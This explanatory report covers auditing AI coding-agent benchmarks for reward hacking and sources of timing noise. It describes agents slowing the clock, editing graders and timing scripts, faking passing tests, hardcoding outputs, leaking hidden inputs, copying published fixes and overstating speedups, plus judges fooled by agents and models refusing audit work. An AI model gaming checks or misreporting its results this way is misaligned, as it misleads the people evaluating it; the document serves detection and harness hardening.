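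In one of the misses, an agent that had to speed up a kernel replaced Python's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed. The agent called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and explained that the agent had made valid optimisations without tampering with any timers. Other checks could easily have caught this. A kernel that really took 1 millisecond would have had a recorded time of 0.001 milliseconds, probably far below its physical limit, and a check like SOL-ExecBench's would have found that the clock function had been replaced.

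METR also tested whether judges need to see an agent's private reasoning. Seeing it made little difference for detecting reward hacking, probably because the cheating has to appear in the agent's code or commands. This is encouraging for audits of coding tools that don't release the model's reasoning, although METR had only a few suitable transcripts for the comparison.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test and found a higher detection rate. It used two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. The prompt was kept close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. With false alarms again at 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking. In one transcript, o3 had to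 build a system that solved programming-contest problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grader, and it edited the library so that every answer would pass. All five judges flagged this as cheating.

Hall and Thompson also found that false alarms rose as they tried to catch more of the real cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November 2026 news report on what appears to be the same study, puts GPT-5's detection rate at about 98% and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, three in five flags would be wrong, though the proportion depends heavily on how rare cheating is among the runs. Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for finding nearly every case. Someone comparing runtimes may need to find nearly every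 case, because one false time can dominate an average speedup.

A judge may also be too ready to accept an agent's own account. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse the evidence, and warned that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. *Aligning Autoresearch* addresses a similar problem by including in its prompt that the judge is not the agent in the transcript and must not continue the session. For the same reason, it makes sense to show a judge the submitted code as well as the agent's description.

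### Logs of file access

A transcript may show only that an agent started a script, but a log of file access shows which files the script opened. On a timed task, the log could show that a program read the expected answers, the reference patch or the harness's timing code.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this kind of logging on tasks in which agents improve machine-learning models. The software recorded every file read or written and which script did it, and marked the files that were off limits during training. It also took a digital fingerprint of the scoring script, because the fingerprint changes if anyone edits the script, and compared the score reported by the agent's copy of the script with the score from a clean copy.

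Atinafu and Cohen counted a run as compromised only if they found direct evidence, meaning a forbidden file access or an altered scoring script. If the two scores differed without such evidence, they labelled the run inconclusive. This rule produced no false accusations in 960 control runs in which the agent changed nothing. But the two scores still disagreed in 11 of the 240 control runs that had no protections. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly accused the agent in those 11 runs. This mistake would be even easier to make on a timed benchmark, because two timings of the same program rarely agree exactly.

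The control runs were an easy test, though, because an honest agent does change things. It might add a harmless line to the scoring script to see more detail, and Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to that script as attempted tampering. They recorded such attempts in half the runs with ordinary agents built on two small models, and no attempts to read forbidden files. Someone would have to read the edits to find out how many were meant to raise the score.

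Network logs can serve a similar purpose. Poolside now records the network requests its agents make. PaperBench, another benchmark for AI agents, has a judge search the logs for forbidden web addresses and mark the runs for review, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). But a program can cheat without opening a file or a web page. The kernel program that METR caught took the scoring code's answer from memory, so a file-access log would not have recorded the cheating.

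### Why audits of the same benchmark disagree

The Dreadnode audit shows how much an estimate of cheating depends on the method. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents could use the web, where solutions to many of these puzzles are available. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model on every puzzle under three sets of instructions, one of which didn't mention cheating. The analysis covers 1,495 of the 1,518 runs, because one model barely attempted the puzzles under one set of instructions.

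Claude Sonnet 4.6 first judged each transcript. The researchers read several hundred transcripts themselves and found that it tended to miss cheating in those with more than 100 messages, such as a search for the flag file at step 200. They therefore added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious text, but it raised many false alarms. For example, a command that reads a flag file is cheating if it runs on the agent's own machine, but it is the goal of the exercise if it is part of an attack on the target. Claude looked again at each case where it and the program disagreed, and a human reviewer settled any remaining disagreements.

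When agents were given no instruction about cheating, 78 of their 210 successful runs (37.1%) contained signs of it. Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of its logs, and a 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, successful or not. On that basis, Dreadnode's figure would be 15.4% (78 cheated successes out of 506 attempts). The definitions of cheating also differ. Dreadnode counted any search that named the puzzle or the competition, whereas Stein, Brown and colleagues counted runs in which the agent solved the puzzle by finding a published solution or overwriting the tests.

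The instructions also made a large difference. When agents were told to solve the puzzles legitimately, the share of successes with signs of cheating fell to 14.7%. Sterner instructions, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, reduced it to 5.9%, close to the 3.4% in the earlier study. Apart from the one excluded set of runs, the models and the auditing method did not change. Two audits can therefore produce very different cheating rates even if both detect cheating equally well.

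An agent that cheats on a puzzle may also be able to solve it honestly, so Dreadnode's figure also doesn't mean that 37.1% of the successes depended on cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 puzzles when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 11 of those solutions showed signs of it. When told to work legitimately, it solved 20, none with signs of cheating, so it evidently could have solved most of those 11 honestly. Similarly, an auditor who finds that an agent cheated has to discard its recorded time, but the finding doesn't show how fast an honest program by the same agent would have been.

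Kouremetis and colleagues didn't independently measure the accuracy of their judge, an Anthropic model that was also one of the 22 models they tested. Hall and Thompson ask whether AI judges go easier on models from their own company, but haven't answered this yet. A strong bias of that kind seems unlikely here, since Anthropic's models had the highest rate of attempted cheating (44.2% of puzzles) when the instructions didn't mention cheating, but a smaller bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

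### What a careful reader can still miss

Some cheating leaves code that looks ordinary. In one SOL-ExecBench submission, the kernel contained a real calculation and produced correct output. The program recorded the kernel's steps once so that it could replay them quickly, but a mismatch between two pieces of software left the recording empty. The first pass did the calculation and filled in the answer, and all the timed replays did nothing. Someone reading the source code would have seen no sign of an attempt to avoid the work.

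Other submissions in the same benchmark hid their contents more directly. They stored compiled machine code as a long string of letters and digits and loaded it when the program ran. Neither a person nor an AI judge can tell what the code does by reading the string. An auditor can ban such code or treat it as suspicious, but a ban would also exclude honest programs packaged the same way.

Auditors often have no transcript to read. If a benchmark collects only the finished programs, they can't tell whether an agent worked out an optimisation or copied it from a later version of the project. Readers of published results usually have even less evidence. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cybersecurity skills, but none of those four mentions auditing the results for cheating.

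Judges also tend to find the kinds of cheating already described to them. Adams and colleagues wrote Poolside's rubrics around hacks the team had already seen, and they acknowledge that the rubrics could miss a new one, so they still have people and AI agents read samples of transcripts without a fixed list of what to look for. If the code, transcript and logs all leave doubt about whether a program does the whole calculation, the auditor can still run it on new inputs.

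## Finding cheating by scoring again under changed conditions

A program that looks up stored answers can have the same recorded time as one that calculates them. If an auditor changes the inputs, the stored answers become useless, while the program that calculates its answers should run about as fast as before. Auditors can test for other kinds of cheating in the same way, by changing something that should matter only to a program that cheats, scoring again, and checking whether the advantage remains.

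An auditor can check whether a finished program exploits the inputs, the clock or the output check by rescoring the same program with new inputs, an independent timer or the original test interface. Rescoring can't expose a copied optimisation, so to check for one the auditor has to block the agent's access to the source of the answer and give it the task again. The new run produces a different program, and the agent also loses any legitimate help it was getting from that source. A fall in score is therefore much easier to interpret after rescoring than after a new run.

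### Rescoring a finished program

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents can speed up small numerical programs. Its scoring software generates inputs from secret seeds, the starting values for a random-number generator. While working, an agent can request its speedup on inputs from one seed, but the final grade uses inputs from another. When Budanaz and colleagues weakened these protections and kept the inputs fixed, one agent's program reached a speedup of 5,309×. The program had stored its result and reused it when it recognised the same input by its memory address and a few sampled values. On new inputs, it was still 20× faster than the original, so the cheat had inflated its speedup about 265-fold.

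New inputs have to break the pattern a program exploits. In another task, agents could read the code that generated the practice inputs, which always put the only match in one part of the data. Twelve final programs searched that part first. They passed on every input this generator could produce but failed when there was an earlier match elsewhere, which the task allowed. The judge caught them because it used a different generator, hidden from the agents. Cui and colleagues sensibly propose that an optimisation should keep roughly the same benefit when equivalent data replace the hidden test data. The replacement data should cover whatever the task permits, including cases missing from the original test data.

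Secret inputs can also leak through the timer. One agent in HPCAgent-Bench tried to find the size of the hidden input, but the scoring tool returned only a speedup. The agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from the hidden values, so that it could work them out from the reported speedup. The final grade used different inputs, so this didn't help, and the agent's final program was about as fast as the original.

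If the agent may have changed the timing script, the auditor can rescore with an untouched copy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication four times faster. It cut the number of timed repetitions from ten to two, added 50 milliseconds to the original program's time, and made a superficial change to the code. The reported speedup was 5.1×, of which 4.7× came from the edits to the benchmark. If the two effects multiply, the program itself was only about 1.1 times faster.

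Running the tests in a clean copy of the whole environment protects against more than edited scripts. The original harness for SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same sandbox, or isolated computing environment, where the agent had worked. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, show that a dummy agent could get full marks without touching the source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their revised harness saves the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. This removes the fake Python program but not any cheat inside the patch itself.

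A fall from 1.05× to 1.00× after rescoring is not evidence of cheating, since Liu and colleagues saw larger differences between identical programs. Rescoring some control results the same way also helps. If ordinary programs lose as much speed as the suspicious one, the new conditions have probably made the task harder for all programs.

Changing the hardware is a poor test for cheating, because normal optimisation can tie a program to one type of processor. When Budanaz and colleagues graded programs again on a different type of machine, they had to leave out 29% of those written in C, because these used instructions specific to the first machine's processor.

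### The gap between visible and holdout scores

Many benchmarks build in rescoring by using holdout tests as well as visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between an agent's scores on the two, calculated as the visible pass rate minus the holdout pass rate. Each visible test checks one feature, and the holdout tests combine the same features without adding any requirements. The tests check correctness, not speed. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

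In one task, an agent had to write a compiler to translate C programs into machine code. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and returned those. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the holdout tests. Earlier in the same attempt, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the holdout tests. The search software that chose between versions, which members of the SpecBench team had helped build, dropped the real compiler because it scored lower on the visible tests.

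Deliberate tricks like this were rare. A more typical case was a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the holdout tests, because its features didn't work together in a single query. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and holdout scores as reward hacking, but acknowledge that the agent that wrote the database wasn't hacking deliberately.

They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the holdout tests. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The tests used during its development had never covered such programs. A gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that the visible score is too high, but weak evidence that anyone cheated.

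An appendix to SpecBench describes an earlier study by the same team that applies this idea to runtimes. The study compares a public metric, which the agent sees and tries to improve, with a private metric closer to real use. For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public metric is the speedup of a kernel running alone, and the private metric is the speedup in training a complete model that uses the kernel. For ten optimisation puzzles from ALE-Bench, the public metric is the score on a few test cases, and the private metric is the score on the full set.

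The hacking rate is the percentage of results in which the public metric improved and the private one did not. The hacking gap measures how far apart the two improvements are, each as a fraction of its own baseline:

hacking gap = relative public improvement − relative private improvement

Suppose a kernel runs 80% faster alone and makes training 10% faster. The gap is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but the result doesn't count towards the hacking rate because both metrics improved. A kernel that runs 5% faster alone and makes training 1% slower does count, although its gap is only 0.06.

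The hacking rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the percentage of tasks with a public gain exceeded the percentage with a private gain by 26.4 points after 10 steps of optimisation and by 57.8 points after 100. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate (84.0%) but the smallest average gap, while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate (70.5%) but the largest gap. Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of hacking lowered the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points at the best settings but made no difference at others, and it sometimes raised the rate on ALE-Bench.

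These rates greatly overstate the share of agents that cheated. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster. Timing noise could easily turn that into an apparent slowdown, and an honest optimisation would then count as a hack. The study does show that a kernel's speedup in isolation poorly predicts its benefit in use, and that the problem grew as the agents kept optimising.

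### A regex engine's false lead

*The benchmarkpocalypse* (Dan Luu, 2026) describes a program that got different results under several kinds of rescoring. The program, FRE, is a regex engine, which searches text for patterns such as email addresses. Luu left an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop for a month to build it, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark but almost no supervision. The agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as the standard Rust engine on rebar, a large set of regex benchmarks.

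Luu first tried a holdout set, the benchmarks for the search tool ripgrep. FRE was ten times slower than the Rust engine on this set, not counting the searches Luu gave up waiting for. Luu then told the agent that a holdout set existed and would be used to judge its work. After the agent made further changes, FRE was 2.4 times slower on the holdout set.

Luu then checked how the agent had been running rebar and found that FRE's lead there was false too. The lead had looked like overfitting because it was absent elsewhere, but the agent had changed the interface in a way that allowed FRE extra optimisations, despite instructions to run the benchmarks as published. After Luu had this corrected, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust engine. The altered interface had therefore improved FRE's relative speed by a factor of about 2.1 (1.4 × 1.5).

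The agent worked for a few more hours and reported that FRE was 1.28 times faster. Luu looked for another minute and found more problems. In one benchmark, FRE was searching many lines at once when it was supposed to go line by line. In another, it returned the number of matches without reading the text. The second is arguably a fair optimisation, since the pattern matches any ordinary text exactly once, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to time a search. With a set of such problems fixed, FRE was 1.4 times slower. The agent then worked overnight and reported that FRE was 1.5 times faster. Luu stopped there, so nobody has checked that figure in the same way.

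Luu concludes that telling the agent about the holdout set worked better than telling it not to cheat or overfit, and the Pandoc runs showed a similar pattern. A plausible reason is that an agent told only not to cheat can still expect the visible score to count, whereas telling it about a holdout set gives it a reason to make its program work more generally.

The evidence is thin, though. FRE is one program, and the agent kept working on it between the two measurements, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Luu hasn't tried enough examples to know whether the finding generalises, and warns that the numbers come from a quick write-up and are more likely than usual to be wrong.

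### Running the agent again in a sealed environment

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used a sealed environment to measure how much agents gained from looking up answers. In a sealed environment, the agent can't reach the web or the project's version history. Naman Jain describes the study in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026).

Cursor first had an AI judge read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing the judge which runs had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's version history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

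Cursor then ran the agents again in a stricter harness. The harness deleted the version history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for a list of sites for installing software packages. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Sealed | Fall (points) |
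|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The sealed environment also reversed the order of Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6 Max on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 led by almost three points in the standard harness and trailed by more than four in the sealed one.

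Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison because Composer 2.5 is its own model. The finding is more credible because it is unflattering to Composer, whose score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro. But Jain also uses the finding to argue for benchmarks based on private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

The 63% is the share of successful runs in which Opus retrieved the fix, while the 14-point fall measures how much its score depended on doing so. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, Opus retrieved the fix in successful runs on about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1). If it had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its sealed score would have been about 32%. It was 73%, so Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer.

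Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion. One model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) when the researchers blocked GitHub. The fall in score therefore underestimates how often agents copied.

The fall in score can also overstate the benefit of copying, because the web and the version history have legitimate uses, such as looking up documentation or reading old changes to find out why the code is written as it is. Cursor's harness removed the project's earlier history as well as the later fix. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point on both benchmarks, which suggests that losing this legitimate help made little difference, at least for that model. A newer model that makes better use of documentation might lose more. Jain accepts that open access is sometimes part of what a benchmark should measure, and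 treats the fall only as a rough measure of the combined effect. The size of the fall also depends on the prompt, since agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Results also vary from run to run. Dan and colleagues cite another revision of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Blocking a source of answers shouldn't help an honest agent, so the 15 new passes show that some results change for other reasons. Some of the 186 probably did too, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

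On timed tasks this variation can be large. Budanaz and colleagues had one model attempt the same kernel 20 times under identical conditions. It used four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51× to 100×. If an auditor suspected that a 100× result was copied and a single sealed run gave 2×, the agent might just have chosen a different algorithm. The auditor would need several runs with the suspected source available and several without it. Speedups varied much less on another kernel, so the number of runs needed depends on the task.

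Sealing an environment also doesn't stop agents from trying to cheat. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model in a sealed environment still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of the agents that Dan and colleagues tested couldn't download a fix, so they forged the software packages the tests relied on. Because of such attempts, someone still has to read the transcripts from a sealed run. And sealing can't remove a solution the model remembers from training.

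### Auditing the harness itself

Researchers can also look for weaknesses in a harness before using it to score agents. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The coding agent identifies how the benchmark is scored and where the scoring software relies on something that a tested agent could alter. It checks for eight known types of flaw, then tries to build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available in a normal evaluation.

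BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. On one, a nine-line file made every test report a pass. The test software loaded the file automatically, and the harness didn't remove it because it wasn't on the list of files to reset. Running the tests in a fresh environment wouldn't have prevented this, since the file was part of the agent's submitted patch.

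Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it often found another way in. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share had dropped from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had basic design flaws that small repairs couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the scoring software in the same process. These percentages measure how much a determined attacker could exploit, not how often agents cheat in ordinary runs.

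Repairing a harness can also make it reject honest work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass the tests without doing the task, a fixer changes the tests to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the tests can still be passed. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the rounds run out.

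A benchmark needs to protect its timing of the reference program as well as its timing of the agent's kernel, because the speedup is calculated from both. One of the hacker's exploits on KernelBench made the reference program do extra work before each timing, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862× without making the hacker's own kernel faster.

Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired harnesses by having a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack them, both with hints from published exploits and without hints.

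| Benchmark | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Successful attacks with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Successful attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Successful attacks with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Successful attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Honest attempts that passed | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The loop worked much better on KernelBench, where all the tasks share the same scoring code, so one repair can protect them all. Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, has more kinds of exploit to block, and the repairs there lowered honest agents' scores by about 11 points.

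The final KernelBench harness rejected every honest attempt because the fixer had blocked the standard method of loading a custom kernel. The block caused no failures during the repairs because, to save computation, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that didn't use that method. After they relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed, the same as before the repairs, and the attacks still failed.

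The 0% also needs qualifying, because an attack counted as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12×. The threshold was meant to exclude some fast kernels whose lower-precision arithmetic was arguably legitimate, but a cheat with a smaller speedup would also have counted as a failed attack, even though it could be enough to reverse the order of two agents.

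## Where timing noise comes from and why it tends to make results slow

Timing noise can also reverse the ranking of two agents, even if neither has cheated. Most of its causes make programs slower. Some force a program to wait, which lengthens its elapsed time but hardly changes its CPU time. Others make the processor execute the program's instructions more slowly, which lengthens both. Comparing the two times is therefore a good first step in finding the cause of a slow result.

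### Delays that make a program wait

When a machine has more active threads than cores, the operating system makes them take turns. If a single-threaded program's elapsed time is much longer than its CPU time, and it read little from disk or the network, it probably spent most of the difference waiting for a core. The Linux *time* command can also report how often the system paused the program to run something else, and a high count supports this explanation.

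A CPU quota can cause a similar delay even on a machine with idle cores. Benchmarks often run programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own resource limits. On Linux, a quota usually limits how much CPU time a container can use in each 100-millisecond period. If the limit equals one core, the container gets 100 milliseconds of CPU time per period. A program with four busy threads uses that up in 25 milliseconds, then has to stop for the remaining 75. Linux counts the periods in which this happens. The delay doesn't depend on other jobs, so it will recur on an idle machine with the same quota.

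In the cloud, a virtual machine is a simulated computer that usually shares a physical one with other customers' virtual machines. If one of those is using the core, everything inside the waiting virtual machine stops. Linux can often report the lost time, which it labels "steal". Some cheaper virtual machines also slow down when they use up an allowance of credits. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) found that a database on such a machine lost more than half its speed when its disk credits ran out. Repeated timings can then fall into a fast group and a slow group, although the program hasn't changed.

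Programs also wait for disk reads. The operating system keeps recently used files in spare memory, called the disk cache. After a restart this cache is empty, or cold, so the first run has to read its files from disk, while later runs can read them from memory. The usual sign is one slow run followed by several faster ones, all with about the same CPU time.

### Conditions that slow the processor down

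A program can have a core to itself and still slow down, because the cores share part of the cache and the path to main memory. If a job on another core fills the shared cache with its own data, the program has to fetch its data from main memory again. The operating system counts these stalls as CPU time, so a single-threaded program's CPU usage stays near 100% despite the slowdown. Counters built into the processor can show the cause, because the number of instructions stays the same while the number of cache misses rises.

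Iorga, Sorensen and Donaldson (2018), in *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?*, tested how much programs on other cores can slow a program down. On one core of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, they ran a program that adds two lists of numbers. On the other three cores they ran programs designed to disrupt the cache. With settings chosen by hand, these made the first program 1.14 times slower. With settings found by a two-hour automated search, they made it 10.08 times slower. On a small Intel board, the slowdowns were 1.36 and 1.66 times. Ordinary jobs on a large server should cause much less slowdown than programs designed to cause it, but the experiment shows that running a program on its own core doesn't guarantee a steady runtime.

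Heat can slow a program on an otherwise idle machine. When a processor gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed, so the same instructions take longer. The slowdown often builds up over a long session, and readings of temperature and clock speed can confirm it. Iorga and colleagues discarded any measurement that ended with the processor above 80 degrees.

Warm-up affects languages such as Java, whose just-in-time compilers translate a program into fast machine code while it runs. Early repetitions use a slower form of the program and may compete with the compiler for the processor. Times typically fall over the first few repetitions and are high again after the process restarts. Partly for this reason, *SysLLMatic* (2025), a system that optimises software with language models, used 10 warm-up executions and 20 measured ones for large Java programs, compared with 2 and 5 for small benchmarks.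 If the task is meant to time startup as well, warm-up is part of the runtime rather than noise.

### How large the delays are in practice

Freischuetz and colleagues measured more than 43,000 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud over 68 weeks. On machines without the credit system, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 1% for tests of the processor and disk, about 5% for memory, and roughly 9% to 14% for the cache and operating-system operations. They attribute the stability of the processor and disk to better isolation between tenants. Cloud providers often don't limit how much memory or cache bandwidth each tenant uses.

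Neighbours have much larger effects when they are deliberately disruptive. *Causal Inference for Quantifying Noisy Neighbor Effects in Multi-Tenant Cloud Environments* (2026) reports that tenants doing mainly calculation lost 33% of their processor performance when neighbours loaded the processor, and 36% when neighbours loaded the network. The network load probably had this effect because network traffic keeps interrupting the processor. Tenants that relied on the disk lost 66% when neighbours loaded the disk. These figures are compatible with the Azure results because the Azure study sampled ordinary conditions, while this one created bad ones.

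*Overhead Measurement Noise in Different Runtime Environments* (2024) cites research by Volpert and colleagues, who found that containers isolated calculation well but gave less stable measurements for programs that read and write a lot of data. An optimisation can therefore change how vulnerable a program is to noise. For example, if an agent replaces a calculation with a large table of precomputed values, the new program may run faster on an idle machine but slow down more when other programs are using the cache.

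### Why the slow tail is long

Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, model these effects as extra instructions inserted between the program's own. The extra instructions don't change the result, but each takes some time. The measured time is then:

T = t₀ + X₁τ₁ + X₂τ₂ + …

Here t₀ is the time the program would take without interruptions, τ₁ is the length of one kind of delay, and X₁ is the number of times that delay occurs. The other terms describe other kinds of delay. No delay is negative, so T can't be less than t₀. The full model also includes a small clock error, positive or negative, that matters mainly for programs that finish within a few microseconds.

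Suppose a program takes 1 second when nothing interrupts it. Each run has about twenty interruptions of 1 millisecond, and one run in twenty also has a half-second pause. Nineteen timings in twenty will be about 1.02 seconds, and the other will be about 1.52. The mean is 1.045 seconds. A normal timing is only 0.025 seconds below the mean, while a delayed one is 0.475 seconds above it, nineteen times as far away.

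Rare long delays cause this lopsided shape. Frequent short delays, if they occur independently, add up to a similar total in each run, so they produce a narrow and fairly symmetrical spread. A rare long delay affects only a few runs but makes them much slower. There is no matching tail of fast runs because the program's own work takes a minimum amount of time.

This is also the argument for using the minimum. If each timing is t₀ plus some error that isn't negative, the fastest timing must have the smallest error. In the example, as the measurement is repeated, the mean settles at 1.045 seconds, which includes the average delay from the pauses, while the minimum stays close to 1.02 or falls slightly below it. Even if half of all timings included a long pause, the chance that five independent timings all did would be 1 in 32. But timings taken one after another may not be independent, because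 a neighbour's job that lasts an hour could slow all five.

The median would also give about 1.02 seconds in this example. Chen and Revels prefer the minimum because real timings can form two clusters. They ran 100 trials of a small benchmark, with 10,000 timings in each, and found that the median depended on which cluster a trial captured. The distribution of minimums had a single peak in every case they examined. They built their method into BenchmarkTools, a package for the Julia programming language. Julia's developers use the package to check whether proposed changes slow the language down.

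In this model, repetition can fail. If a delay of length τ follows each of a program's *k* instructions, every execution takes t₀ + *k*τ, so neither the mean nor the minimum recovers t₀, however many times the tester repeats the measurement.

The assumption that noise only adds time can fail because many processors can briefly raise their clock speed, which makes a program run faster. Chen and Revels assume that testers have already fixed the power settings to prevent this. If testers haven't, the minimum may be a timing taken during a temporary boost.

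Choosing between the minimum, median and mean doesn't help if the harness takes only one timing, because all three are then the same number. According to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026), EffiBench and Mercury, two benchmarks of code written by language models, run each program only once per task.

### When the minimum misleads

Some programs have no single true runtime. *Minimum Times Tend to Mislead When Benchmarking* (Tratt, 2019) gives the example of a program that goes through a table of English words until it finds a particular one. The programming language shuffles the table each time the program starts, so the word may come early or late. Ten executions took between 0.080 and 0.501 seconds. The program had nearly a whole core to itself each time, so waiting can't explain the difference. Its runtime closely followed the number of steps it executed. On an otherwise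 idle server, 100,000 executions produced an almost flat spread of times, and the minimum would describe only the runs in which the word came earliest.

In a second example, Tratt compares two ways of finding a random word in a list. A linear search checks the words one by one, while a binary search sorts the list and then repeatedly halves the part it still has to check. The linear search had the lower minimum time, 0.009 seconds against 0.010, because the word was sometimes near the start of the list, but it was usually much slower. Someone who compared only the minimum times would choose the program that most users would find worse.

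The minimum can also hide a fault that appears only on some machines. Freischuetz and colleagues ran 30 sessions of an automatic tuner to find fast settings for the PostgreSQL database, then tried the best settings from each session on new virtual machines. The settings from 13 of the sessions gave unstable performance, and some lost more than 70% of their speed. The database was choosing between two ways of carrying out a query. It estimated that they would take almost the same time, but one took about a hundred times longer, and small differences between machines changed which one it chose. The fastest timing would have concealed this, so the tuner they built scores each group of settings by its worst result.

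These objections are convincing for programs whose own behaviour varies, but the case for using the minimum time still holds when a program does the same work every time, because the machine is then mostly responsible for the slow timings. Counting executed instructions can help to separate the two cases, since the count rises when the program does more work but changes little when another program on the machine slows memory access. If the count varies a lot, a benchmark should report the whole spread of times, or at least a typical time and a slow one.

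### Bias that repetition doesn't remove

Random interference changes from one timing to the next, while a fixed bias shifts all timings taken under the same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) makes this distinction for a remote service that runs and times programs. Small scheduling delays vary between runs, but an upgrade to the service can shift many measurements in the same direction. If the harness times one agent's programs before the upgrade and another's afterwards, more repetitions on each side won't make the comparison fair.

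Fixed bias can also come from details that seem irrelevant. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, measured how much a compiler's higher optimisation setting speeds up programs compared with a lower one. They varied only the amount of unused text in the environment, a block of settings that the operating system passes to every program. For one program, lbm, the measured speedup ranged from 0.88 (apparently 12% slower) to 1.09 (apparently 9% faster).

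A program's environment variables occupy memory next to its working data. Adding text to them moves the data to different addresses, and the processor handles some arrangements faster than others. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the starting address of the working data. The effect then disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment variables into another part of memory.

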